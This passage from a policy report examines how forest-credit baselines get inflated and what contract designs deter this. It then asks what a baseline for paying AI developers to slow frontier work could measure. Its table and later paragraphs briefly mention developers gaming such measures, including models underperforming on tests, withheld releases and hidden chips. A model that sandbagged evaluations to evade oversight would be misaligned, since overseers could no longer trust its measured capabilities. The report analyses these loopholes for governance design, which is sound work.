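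Schneider and colleagues point out that a reference level that cannot rise is cautious only if countries keep taking part. Outside the airline scheme, countries have no duty to renew, so a country can leave if its level has become too strict. Schneider and colleagues also want the level to fall over the longer term even without new data, because a five-year average lags behind any decline in forest clearing.

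The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, set up under Article 6.4 to succeed the CDM, the scheme that paid the refrigerant factories, already requires a falling baseline. The standard its supervisory body adopted in 2025, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, has one adjustment for the first year and another for later years. Scoop's reprint of the announcement, *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, gives the example of a baseline that starts 10% below business as usual. The baseline must then fall by at least 1% a year. According to the text quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025), that percentage is of baseline emissions in the year crediting starts, so the yearly step does not shrink as the baseline falls.

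With an initial cut of 10% and the minimum yearly step, a level of 10 Mt would become

level in year *k* = 10 − 1 − 0.1 × (*k* − 1)

This gives 9.0 Mt in the first year and 8.6 Mt in the fifth. If emissions stay at 8 Mt, the country earns credits for 4 Mt over the five years instead of 10 Mt.

These rules apply to methods for earning credits under the Article 6.4 mechanism. They do not bind the forest programmes described so far, because a country that sells credits through ART or reports REDD+ results to the UNFCCC is using a different system. A forest activity would have to meet the standard if it sought credits from the mechanism. Schneider and colleagues use the standard as a benchmark and argue that ART should match it.

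The standard also calls for a separate, conservative estimate of business as usual, which the developer compares with the adjusted baseline before choosing one. An earlier UNFCCC draft defined the adjustment as the difference between business-as-usual emissions and the lowered crediting level. Herold and colleagues noted that the UN's REDD+ decisions never recognised this distinction between the two levels. California's regulators did separate them in the draft *California Tropical Forest Standard*, which has one chapter on the reference level and another on the crediting baseline. A separate estimate of business as usual gives reviewers a figure to challenge, but it can be inflated like any other forecast.

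### Paying for a share of the result

A flat discount is simpler. A payer who takes a quarter off every result would pay for 1.5 Mt in the example, however good or bad the measurements were.

The Green Climate Fund's pilot worked in a similar way, except that the share depended on a score. The fund graded each application, including its reference level and the reporting of its results, and used the score to scale the number of tonnes it paid for. It bought 18.8 Mt from Brazil, almost exactly three-quarters of what Brazil had offered.

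Such a discount does little when the seller has far more credits than the payer will buy. Brazil had offered only 2% of its results, so it could have offset a one-quarter discount by offering about 33 Mt, unless the fund's volume limit prevented it. The fund's 2024 policy of requiring the UN analysis before payment does not replace a discount, because that analysis does not test the reference level against business as usual.

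Payers also hold back credits in case the forest burns or someone clears it later. In the north of the Republic of Congo, the Carbon Fund programme held back 35% of its 2020 reductions to cover measurement errors and later losses. If emissions would have been the same without the programme, it did not earn the remaining 65% either.

Under TREES 2.0, contributions to these reserves start from a maximum of 25%, and countries with much forest and little clearing automatically contribute less because their past emissions have varied little. ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026) points out that this is inconsistent, because the same countries receive a higher reference level on the assumption that their forests face growing pressure. If the pressure is growing, stable past emissions are weak evidence of low emissions in the future. The ICVCM made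 removing the automatic reduction a condition of its quality label.

TREES 2.0 also takes a percentage off these countries' credits, but only if their emissions rise to at least 15% above the five-year average. The ICVCM thought emissions were unlikely to stay just below that threshold for long. It also found too little evidence for a better threshold, and it considered penalizing every small rise impractical because forest emissions fluctuate naturally.

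For its label, however, the ICVCM requires a country to give not only evidence of past efforts but also independent evidence that its emissions are likely to increase. An auditor must confirm that the expected increase is similar to the amount added to the country's reference level. Unlike a percentage deduction from the credits, this condition directly addresses whether the level is inflated.

### Which countries lose from a cut?

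The table applies the main devices to both countries in the example. It assumes that each country keeps its emissions at 8 Mt and that the cost of saving a tonne rises steadily from zero to $5. The country with the accurate level spends $5 million a year to save 2 Mt, and the one with the inflated level spends $1.25 million to save 0.5 Mt. The last column assumes that a country doesn't take part if it would lose money.

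| Rule | Tonnes paid for (Mt a year) | Payment to each country ($ million) | Net gain, accurate level ($ million) | Net gain, inflated level ($ million) | Payer's cost per additional tonne, both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 2.00 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 8.75 | $8.00 |
| Carbon Fund band | 1.84 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 7.95 | $7.36 |
| TREES 2.0 formula | 1.68 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 | $6.72 |
| Flat discount of a quarter | 1.50 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | $6.00 |
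| Full half-width of the 90% interval | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.75 | $4.00 |
| Article 6.4 example, average of five years | 0.80 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.75 | $8.00 |

Moderate cuts save the payer money. A flat discount of a quarter lowers the cost of an additional tonne from $8 to $6. But each cut takes the same sum from both countries, and the country with the accurate reference level has less profit to lose.

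Under the Article 6.4 example, the country with the accurate level would lose $1 million a year, so it stays out and its 2 Mt of reductions are lost. The payer is left with only the country whose level is inflated, and again pays $8 per additional tonne, but for a fifth of the reductions. If the accurate country's costs followed the flatter curve that empirical studies suggest, it could accept payment for a smaller share of the gap.

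The table also omits a drawback of percentage discounts that lower reference levels avoid. A 25% discount cuts the payment for saving one more tonne from $5 to $3.75, so both countries would protect somewhat less forest.

Sellers may also raise their proposed levels in anticipation of a cut. A government that expects a 10% cut in its level can propose 11.1 Mt and end up with 10 Mt. If it expects the payer to take a quarter off the result instead, it can propose 10.67 Mt and still receive the full $10 million. A government that submits its honest estimate then receives less than one that pads its figure, and if the payer responds with a larger cut, padding becomes more attractive.

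How far a government can raise its reference level to offset an expected discount depends on the rules for setting the level. If the payer fixes the years and checks the maps, the government can't simply add 10% to a historical average, but it can assume faster growth in an adjustment for national circumstances. The low uncertainties that Yanai and colleagues found would be consistent with countries trying to avoid deductions, but they are not evidence that any country raised its level because it expected a discount.

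## Can a contract be designed so that a country gains nothing by overstating its baseline?

A payer who can't tell accurate reference levels from inflated ones has a hidden information problem, as economists call it. One side of the contract knows something that determines what the contract is worth, and the other side doesn't. Economists have looked for contract terms under which the informed side gains nothing by misstating what it knows.

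Millard-Ball (2012), in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, explains why governments usually know more than the payer about their own baselines. A government knows which roads, taxes and regulations it had planned, and it can revise its forecast every year, while the payer sets the baseline once. The payer could recalculate the baseline as conditions change, but if a baseline for transport emissions depends on fuel prices, a government that raises fuel taxes also lowers its own baseline and earns nothing for the measure. Similarly, an AI developer would know more about its own plans than a payer would.

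This knowledge hurts the payer in two ways. One is adverse selection, where participants with generous baselines are more likely to join a voluntary scheme. The other is information rent, the extra payment a participant gets because it knows its business-as-usual path better than the payer does. Millard-Ball cites evidence of adverse selection from the US Acid Rain Program, which let some power plants opt in to trading permits for sulphur dioxide. Generating units with baselines above their business-as-usual emissions were more likely to join. This raised emissions, and the harm outweighed the savings from cheaper pollution control.

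### Who joins when the payer has to guess

van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger Is Better*, worked out who joins a forest scheme under these conditions. Their model divides a forest into plots of equal size. Each owner knows the profit from clearing a plot, which may be negative, and clears it if the profit is greater than any payment for keeping the trees. The payer sees only an estimate:

estimated profit = true profit + error

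If the estimate is high enough, the payer assumes that the owner would clear the plot, so it offers to pay for keeping the forest. Otherwise it assumes that the forest would stay and offers nothing.

| True profit from clearing | Payer expects clearing | Payer expects the forest to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Owner collects money for doing nothing | Owner keeps the forest, unpaid |
| Between zero and the payment | Owner joins and keeps the forest | Owner stays out and clears |
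| Above the payment | Owner clears | Owner clears |

The payer wastes money on some owners who would never have cleared their land, and offers nothing to others who would have stopped clearing if paid.

In the main example, the profit from clearing averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the payer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the payment is 0.5 a plot. Of every 100 plots, about 84 would stay forested anyway, 9 are worth saving at that price, and 7 are so profitable to clear that their owners would refuse the payment. The payer saves only 5.3 of the 9 and also pays for 4.4 plots that nobody would have cleared. Its cost per plot saved is therefore

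0.5 × (1 + 4.4/5.3) = 0.91

### Does a larger area solve the problem?

The results improve greatly when the payer sets one baseline for a group of plots and the owner has to enter all of them or none.

| Plots in each unit | Plots saved per 100 | Unearned share of credits | Cost per plot saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 43% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 27% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2% | 0.51 |
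| Any, if the payer makes no errors | 9.2 | 0% | 0.50 |

In a larger unit, overestimates for some plots cancel underestimates for others. The error in the unit's baseline grows only with the square root of the number of plots, while the owner's expected gain from joining grows in proportion to that number. An owner of 100 plots typically makes a profit of about 2.5 on the 9 plots it saves. Each missing credit costs it 0.5, so it will still join if the baseline is up to about five plots too strict. The 2% in the table is a net figure, in which shortfalls for owners with strict baselines offset most of the excess for owners with generous ones.

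This argument requires errors to be largely independent from plot to plot. Van Benthem and Kerr also ran the 100-plot case with neighbouring plots correlated in both profit and the payer's error. The unearned share was 18% at a correlation of 0.9 and 38% at 0.99. At 0.99, only 37% of units joined, compared with 97% when plots were independent. They note that using larger areas can't remove an error caused by something the payer fails to observe about the whole country.

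Deliberate overstatement is a systematic error. It doesn't cancel out as the area grows, just as other systematic errors remain when a payer supports many programmes. In the model, the payer makes its own estimates and their errors average zero, so deliberate overstatement is left out.

A single national baseline does prevent one kind of manipulation. Van Benthem and Kerr point out in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs* that a seller can no longer enroll only the plots with generous baselines.

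Even schemes that credit whole countries can work badly. Millard-Ball simulated credits for national transport emissions and found that, in most scenarios, over 75% of the credits were unearned under any baseline generous enough to attract more than a negligible number of countries. This was mainly because emissions in fast-growing economies are hard to forecast. The percentage doesn't carry over to forests, but national forest clearing is also hard to forecast.

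### A lower price or a stricter baseline

In the model, paying less for each credit raises the share of credits that are unearned, because owners who never meant to clear will accept any positive payment, while owners who would lose money by not clearing drop out as the price falls. A stricter baseline, under which the payer offers money only when the estimated profit from clearing is well above zero, excludes more of the owners who would have kept their forest anyway.

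The next table compares the two measures for single plots. The first row is from the simulation above, and the other two follow from the same distributions. Under the stricter baseline, only plots with an estimated profit above 0.5 receive credits.

| Terms | Plots saved per 100 | Unearned credits per 100 plots | Unearned share | Cost per plot saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 45% | 0.91 |
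| Payment halved to 0.25 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 63% | 0.67 |
| Payment of 0.5, stricter baseline | 2.7 | 1.2 | 31% | 0.72 |

The lower price and the stricter baseline both save the payer money per plot, but each loses about half of the forest that the scheme would otherwise have saved. The lower price does slightly better here for a fund that wants the most forest for its money. The stricter baseline is much safer if companies use the credits to justify their own emissions, because fewer of the credits are unearned. Van Benthem and Kerr found that a stricter baseline usually improves the quality of credits, though they could not prove this for every possible distribution of profits and errors.

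Neither measure stops a country from overstating its baseline. In the version they published in 2013, van Benthem and Kerr concluded that efficient schemes acceptable to both buyers and sellers always include some discount or strictness, because otherwise buyers would pay too much.

### Paying for all standing forest

The payer could remove the incentive to overstate by dropping the baseline and paying the same amount for every hectare of forest still standing. The owner's claims about the future would then have no effect on the payment. In the model, this flat payment would save all 9.2 of the plots worth saving, because every owner who could be persuaded to keep their forest would keep it.

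It would also cost far more. The payer would have to pay for about 93 of every 100 plots, at a total cost of 46.7, or about 5.1 for each plot saved. That is more than five times the cost per plot saved with a separate baseline for each plot.

*Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents* (Mason 2018) reports that people in the US cleared an average of 1.3 million acres of forest a year between 1982 and 1997, out of roughly 400 million acres outside federal ownership. A subsidy for all 400 million acres would pay for about 300 acres for each acre cleared in a typical year.

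### Paying for results or for policies

Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues also drop the reference level, but they try to avoid paying for everything. In their model, a country's deforestation is

*d* = *θ* − *a*

where *θ* is the area people would have cleared without the contract and *a* is the area the government's policies save. The country knows *θ*, but the donor knows only the range in which it lies. The donor can pay according to *d*, by observing deforestation, or according to *a*, by observing policies.

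In their example, two countries each have 1,000 square kilometres of forest. Without payments, the first would clear 150 and the second 200. Clearing *d* square kilometres is worth *d*(400 − *d*) to a country, so each additional square kilometre is worth less than the last. Policies that save *a* square kilometres cost *a*²/2. The donor would like the first country to clear only 110 and the second only 120. If it knew their baselines, it could pay each country exactly the value it loses by clearing less plus the cost of its policies, which comes to 6,400 for the first and 9,600 for the second.

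If the donor has to rely on what countries tell it and bases payments on observed deforestation, the first country does best by claiming a baseline of 200 square kilometres. It then receives 9,600 for limiting clearing to 120. This requires it to save only 30 square kilometres, which costs it 4,350, so it makes a profit of 5,250. Ordinary reference levels also give countries an incentive to overstate their baselines.

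When the donor pays for policies, a country is tempted to understate its baseline. The second country can claim a baseline of 150 and collect 6,400 for policies that save only 40 square kilometres. Those policies cost it just 2,400, because it still clears 160 square kilometres and gives up only the least valuable land.

| True baseline | Gain from posing as the other country, payment for deforestation | Gain from posing as the other country, payment for policies |
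|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5,250 | −8,000 |
| 200 | −5,750 | 4,000 |

A donor can remove a country's incentive to misstate its baseline by publishing a list of options, such as a payment for each level of deforestation. It sets the payments so that every country does at least as well with the option meant for its true baseline as with any other. The country then gains nothing by overstating, but the donor must pay it an information rent, which is the amount beyond what the country would accept if the donor knew its true baseline.

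The donor can reduce this rent by making the options meant for other countries less attractive. When paying to prevent deforestation, for example, it can let the country with a baseline of 200 clear 130 square kilometres instead of 120, and pay it only 7,350. Another country then gains less by posing as that country, but more forest is cleared.

### A menu with both types of contract

Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues then combine the two forms of payment. Countries with baselines below a threshold choose a contract based on deforestation, and those above it choose one based on policies. A low-baseline country that overstates too much gets a policy contract, which would require more effort than the payment is worth. A high-baseline country that understates too much gets a deforestation contract and has to meet a very low limit on clearing. The incentives to overstate and to understate partly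 offset each other, so the donor needs to pay less rent to keep countries honest.

If every baseline between 150 and 200 is equally likely, the threshold in their example is about 175.5.

| True baseline | Rent, deforestation contracts only | Rent, policy contracts only | Rent with the menu | Contract chosen from the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5,250 | 0 | 3,111 | Deforestation |
| 160 | 3,920 | 520 | 1,781 | Deforestation |
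| 170 | 2,730 | 1,280 | 591 | Deforestation |
| 180 | 1,680 | 2,280 | 484 | Policy |
| 190 | 770 | 3,520 | 1,724 | Policy |
| 200 | 0 | 5,000 | 3,204 | Policy |

The average rent is 1,481 with the menu, compared with 2,333 for deforestation contracts alone and 2,000 for policy contracts alone. If the donor used no such design and every country claimed a baseline of 200, the average rent would be 2,417, so the menu cuts it by 39%. The menu reduces clearing much less, from an average of 120 square kilometres to 118.7, compared with 115 under full information.

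The policy contracts require the donor to know how many square kilometres of forest a policy saves, which is hard to determine. The donor can see a new law or a larger budget for forest rangers, but to work out how much forest either one saved, it must estimate how much people would have cleared otherwise, which is the original problem. If the donor could measure both *a* and *d*, it could add them to find the baseline. In the model it observes only one of them, because monitoring is costly. A contract that bases payment on deforestation alone avoids this difficulty, but in the example it barely reduces the rent.

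### Two-part contracts

In *The Additionality Problem with Offsets* (2013), Charles Mason and Andrew Plantinga designed a menu of contracts that pays only for forest the government can observe. Each landowner chooses a contract with two parts, which Plantinga describes in *How well can we predict land use?* as a payment for every acre of forest and a fixed sum that the owner gives back, called a clawback. Contracts that pay more per acre have larger clawbacks.

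An invented example shows how owners sort themselves. Owner A would keep 80 acres of forest without payment, and owner B would keep 20. For each of them, the first extra acre costs about $1, the second about $2, and so on, so *n* extra acres cost *n*²/2 dollars. The government can't tell which owner is which and offers both of them two contracts:

| Contract | Payment per acre | Clawback | Who chooses it | Acres kept | Net payment | Cost to owner | Owner's gain |
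|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price | $10 | $550 | A | 90 | $350 | $50 | $300 |
| Low price | $5 | $112.50 | B | 25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $0 |

Owner B would lose $300 by choosing the high-price contract, because B has too few acres to offset the clawback. Owner A would gain $300 with either contract, so A has no reason to pose as B. The government gets 15 extra acres for $362.50. A flat payment of $7.50 an acre would produce the same 15 acres but cost $862.50.

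The clawback acts as a baseline, because paying $10 an acre and taking back $550 is the same as paying $10 for every acre above 55. Owner A would have kept 80 acres anyway, so the government knowingly sets A's baseline 25 acres too low in order to get an honest choice. The government can also use that choice afterwards to work out how much of the forest is additional.

Plantinga compared such a menu with a uniform subsidy for three parts of the United States, counting both new forest and avoided clearing.

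| Area | Extra forest (thousand acres) | Government cost, menu ($ million) | Government cost, subsidy ($ million) | Landowners' costs, menu ($ million) | Landowners' costs, subsidy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 181 | 12.0 | 59.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Minnesota | 1,262 | 84.5 | 163.0 | 31.6 | 19.8 |
| Western Oregon and Washington | 7 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The menu cost the government much less but raised the landowners' costs. The invented example has the same drawback, because owner A adds 10 acres and owner B only 5, although an even split would be cheaper. *Contracting for Impure Public Goods* (Mason and Plantinga 2011), an earlier version of the article, estimated that adding 50 million acres of forest nationally would cost the government about $4 billion a year less with the menu. These estimates come from simulations of private land in a country with reliable courts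 and detailed land-use records. A donor dealing with a few dozen forest countries has far less data for estimating what they would do without a contract.

### When no court can enforce the contract

In many regions where people are clearing forest quickly, courts are weak or too expensive to use. *Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts when Formal Enforcement is Absent* (Cordero Salas, Roe and Sohngen, 2012) studies contracts that hold only because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. If either side breaks its promise, they never trade again.

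In the best contract of this kind, the buyer pays nothing in advance. A landholder could take an advance payment and clear the forest anyway, so the buyer pays the whole amount at the end of each period, after checking that the trees are still there. The buyer is then tempted not to pay. Both sides keep their promises only if

*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*V* − *c* − *u* − *π*) ≥ *c* + *u*

Here *V* is the value of the extra forest to the buyer, *c* is the landholder's cost of keeping it, *u* is what the landholder could earn without the contract, and *π* is what the buyer could gain by getting credits elsewhere. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a dollar due next period. The left side is the value of future cooperation, and the right side is the payment due now.

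Suppose the extra forest is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the landholder 4. The landholder could earn 1 without the contract, and the buyer has no alternative. Cooperation then produces a gain of 5 each period and requires a payment of 5, so it can last if *δ* is at least 0.5. If the forest is worth only 6 to the buyer, the gain falls to 1 and *δ* has to be at least 0.83.

Hidden information makes this harder. A landholder who would keep a lot of forest anyway has lower costs, but can claim to have higher ones. To prevent this, the buyer has to pay the landholder a rent, which adds to the amount the buyer is tempted to withhold. In the last example, a rent of 1 raises the minimum *δ* from 0.83 to 0.86. If the two sides value the future less than that, the buyer has to ask for less conservation, or there may be no workable contract.

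Cordero Salas and colleagues rule out renegotiation because a cleared forest takes so long to grow back that the two sides have nothing left to bargain over. That is plausible for a landholder who clears everything the contract was meant to protect. But a country that breaks its promise by clearing an extra 1% still has most of its forest, and a donor who cares about that forest will want a new agreement. The country may expect this and so doubt the threat to end payments, much as the polluters in Calel's model expected the regulator to give in.

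### Could a donor use these contracts?

A donor would need to know the range of likely baselines, and the probability of each, to set the payments. If it expects baselines between 150 and 200 and a country's is 120, the country collects a larger rent than the donor planned. Countries may not know their own baselines precisely either, because baselines depend on future crop prices and fires. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues leave out uncertainty that both sides share. They acknowledge that paying for results makes the country bear the risk of outside events, so the donor may have to add a premium. Poor countries may also be unable to pay for forest protection months or years before the money arrives. An advance loan would help, but the country could keep the money if it later broke the agreement.

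A country that picks the contract for a low baseline reveals to the donor that its baseline is low. When the contract ends, the donor will be tempted to eliminate the rent from the next one, and a country that expects this has a reason to misrepresent its baseline from the start. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues model a single contract, and Cordero Salas and colleagues have the buyer make the same offer every period, so neither model includes this problem. A long contract or a binding promise about renewal would reduce it.

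The donor in the menu model can also make a final offer and walk away if the country refuses. Real donors may be less willing to walk away. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues suggest that Guyana obtained its generous reference level partly because Norway urgently needed to start its forest programme. They think handing payment decisions to an outside body such as the World Bank could make a donor's terms more credible. They also assume that each government can carry out its side of the bargain efficiently, although in practice it may be unable to control illegal loggers or may face ministries that want more farmland.

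Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues propose their menu without citing an agreement that has used one. They describe Norway's agreements with Guyana and Indonesia as combining money for policy changes with payments for lower emissions. Both came in the same package, so neither country made a choice between them that could have revealed its baseline.

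## What could a reference level for frontier AI development measure?

Suppose a group of governments pays an AI company to slow its development of frontier AI. They might make the same offer to a state, or offer something other than money, such as access to models that others build. In each case, someone has to estimate how fast development would otherwise have gone and choose a unit to measure it in. The UN settled the unit for forests in 2011 by requiring tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for AI development.

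Two proposals from November 2026 avoid the problem by relying on limits, which don't need a baseline because they apply whatever a company had planned. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on measurements of their models. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to improve AI, by law or by voluntary commitment. Paying developers to slow down would require a baseline, and it is unclear whether anyone has yet proposed such payments and named a baseline for them.

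A payer could choose among several quantities:

| Measure | What it captures | Who could check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | The scale of training, but not the quality of the algorithms | Mainly the developer | Leave experiments out of the count |
| Chips held | Capacity for research and for serving customers | Chip makers, customs officers, inspectors | Hide chips or rent them from others |
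| Data-centre power | Roughly the same capacity | Electricity suppliers, outside observers | Install more efficient chips |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before its later training | Mainly the developer | Shift effort to the later training |
| Score on a capability index | The combined effect of computation and algorithms | Anyone, once a model is public | Delay releases or underperform on tests |

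### Computation used in training

Regulators already decide which AI models to cover based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point.

The number of operations used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese trade press report. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended one ten times lower. If a payer rewarded a company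 for keeping its training runs small, the company could keep improving its algorithms and collect the money without slowing down much.

Companies usually keep the amount of computation they use for training secret, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought that several of them had probably taken fewer than 10²⁶. If a payer had used his first estimate as the reference level for one of those models, Anthropic would have earned credit for cutting its computation by at least two-thirds without changing anything.

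The thread was mainly about international agreements that inspectors would enforce by monitoring large groups of chips. If a frontier model needs less computation than people thought, a developer can more easily train one undetected. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

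A payer also has to decide which operations to count. Counting only the final training run would leave out the experiments that led to it, so Westover and Sheffield would count the computation that companies spend on "capabilities activities". They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count all of a company's computation, but that would leave the company no room to shift computing power to safety research.

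Research computation does seem to matter for the speed of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Halving the computation while labour stays the same would slow progress by about 27%. The company could make up for this with 76% more research labour, and AI systems now supply part of that labour. So if its AI systems improved enough, a company could halve its research computation, collect the full payment, and lose no speed. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion, that growing research computation explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, doesn't depend on this equation.

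Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another reason to consider measuring computation. Many past algorithmic improvements helped more at larger scale, so a developer with less computation would also have gained less from them. A reference level based on computation would therefore capture some algorithmic progress indirectly, but a payer could not tell how much.

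### Chips and electricity

Chips are easier to check than training runs because companies buy and ship them. The research group Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and uses customs records to work out where chips go. It estimates in *AI chips* that 72% of the computing power from AI chips since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Counting chips alone would understate growth in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A payer would need to convert each type of chip into a common unit of computing power.

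Customs records can also miss chips. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the gap consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. Any smugglers would have been evading American export controls. A state that accepted money to hold fewer chips would have a similar reason to import some without recording them.

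A larger difficulty is that the same chips can train new models or serve customers. A company could buy as many chips as it had planned but slow development by using more of them for customers. It could also stop buying chips and move existing ones from customers to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power. That would address the problem if outsiders could check the figures.

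Electricity raises the same question about use. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its electricity supplier knows how much power it draws. But in the years up to 2025, the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled each year. At those rates, power would grow 8-fold over three years and performance almost 16-fold. A company that agreed to hold its power constant could nearly double its performance over the same period by replacing old chips with new ones.

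Outsiders' estimates of power use can also be inaccurate. Epoch AI bases its figures for chips on their design power rating, which can differ from what they actually draw. If a payer set the reference level from ratings and then measured results from electricity meters, a developer whose chips drew less than their rating would appear to have held back.

### Loss and capability scores

A measure of the models themselves would include the effect of better algorithms. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

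That omission can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, meaning it was the best at predicting text, but it still scored 12 points below o3. A company could also change its loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test. Paying companies to hold loss steady would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the values themselves.

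Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the method doesn't assume how capability changes with time or with training computation. A better algorithm therefore raises the score even if the developer uses no additional computation. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above what the trend predicted.

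Such an index comes closest to what a payer cares about, but its points are harder to price than tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage whichever forest it comes from, while nobody has shown that going from 160 to 174 points adds as much danger as going from 130 to 144. A payer would therefore have to decide what each step was worth.

The scores also have margins of error. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That five-point range equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. When Epoch changed its statistical method in late 2026, the scores of stronger models moved by about one point on average, or roughly 26 days of progress. The payer would therefore have to calculate the reference level and the results with the same version of the method, just as a forest country has to use the same maps for both.

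Benchmarks can be faulty. Of the eight that Epoch AI had most recently reviewed in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra found an unexpected way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, a board game. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

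A company that expected payment would want to show rapid progress in the reference years and slow progress afterwards. It could train its models specifically for the benchmarks in the first period, then delay releases in the second. Outsiders can test only the public models, so they would not know how good the unreleased ones are.

Outside evaluators have begun to look inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) summarised the assessment's finding as Anthropic developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.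 Anthropic had no payment at stake in the assessment. A payer who relied on a similar one would have to trust the evaluator's reading of documents that the payer could not see.

### The same industry, fourteen times the level

Suppose the payer chooses the computing power of new chips, since outsiders can estimate it, and projects it three years ahead by extending past growth:

level after *t* years = today's amount × *g*ᵗ

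Here *g* is the yearly growth factor. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

| Data behind the growth rate | Growth per year | Level after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, 2023 | 6 times | 216 |
| Chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 15.6 |
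| Total capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 35.9 |
| Total capacity, latest year | 2.6 times | 17.6 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 97.3 |

The first two rows differ about fourteenfold. In Nigeria, moving a four-year reference period by one year changed the forest level by 24%.

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and the payer has accepted the sixfold rate, the industry will end up 93% below its reference level without slowing down. If the payer uses the 2.5-fold rate but sales would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, the industry would have to cut its purchases by more than half before it earned anything, and would presumably refuse. The lower rate is more plausible today because 2023 was a surge and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though those signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

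The third row comes from Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the last two come from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's two figures cover the same chips over the same year. Capacity to run agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks) grew faster than raw computing power, because how well a chip runs a model also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. So even with the reference period fixed, a developer would gain by arguing for one unit of measurement over another.

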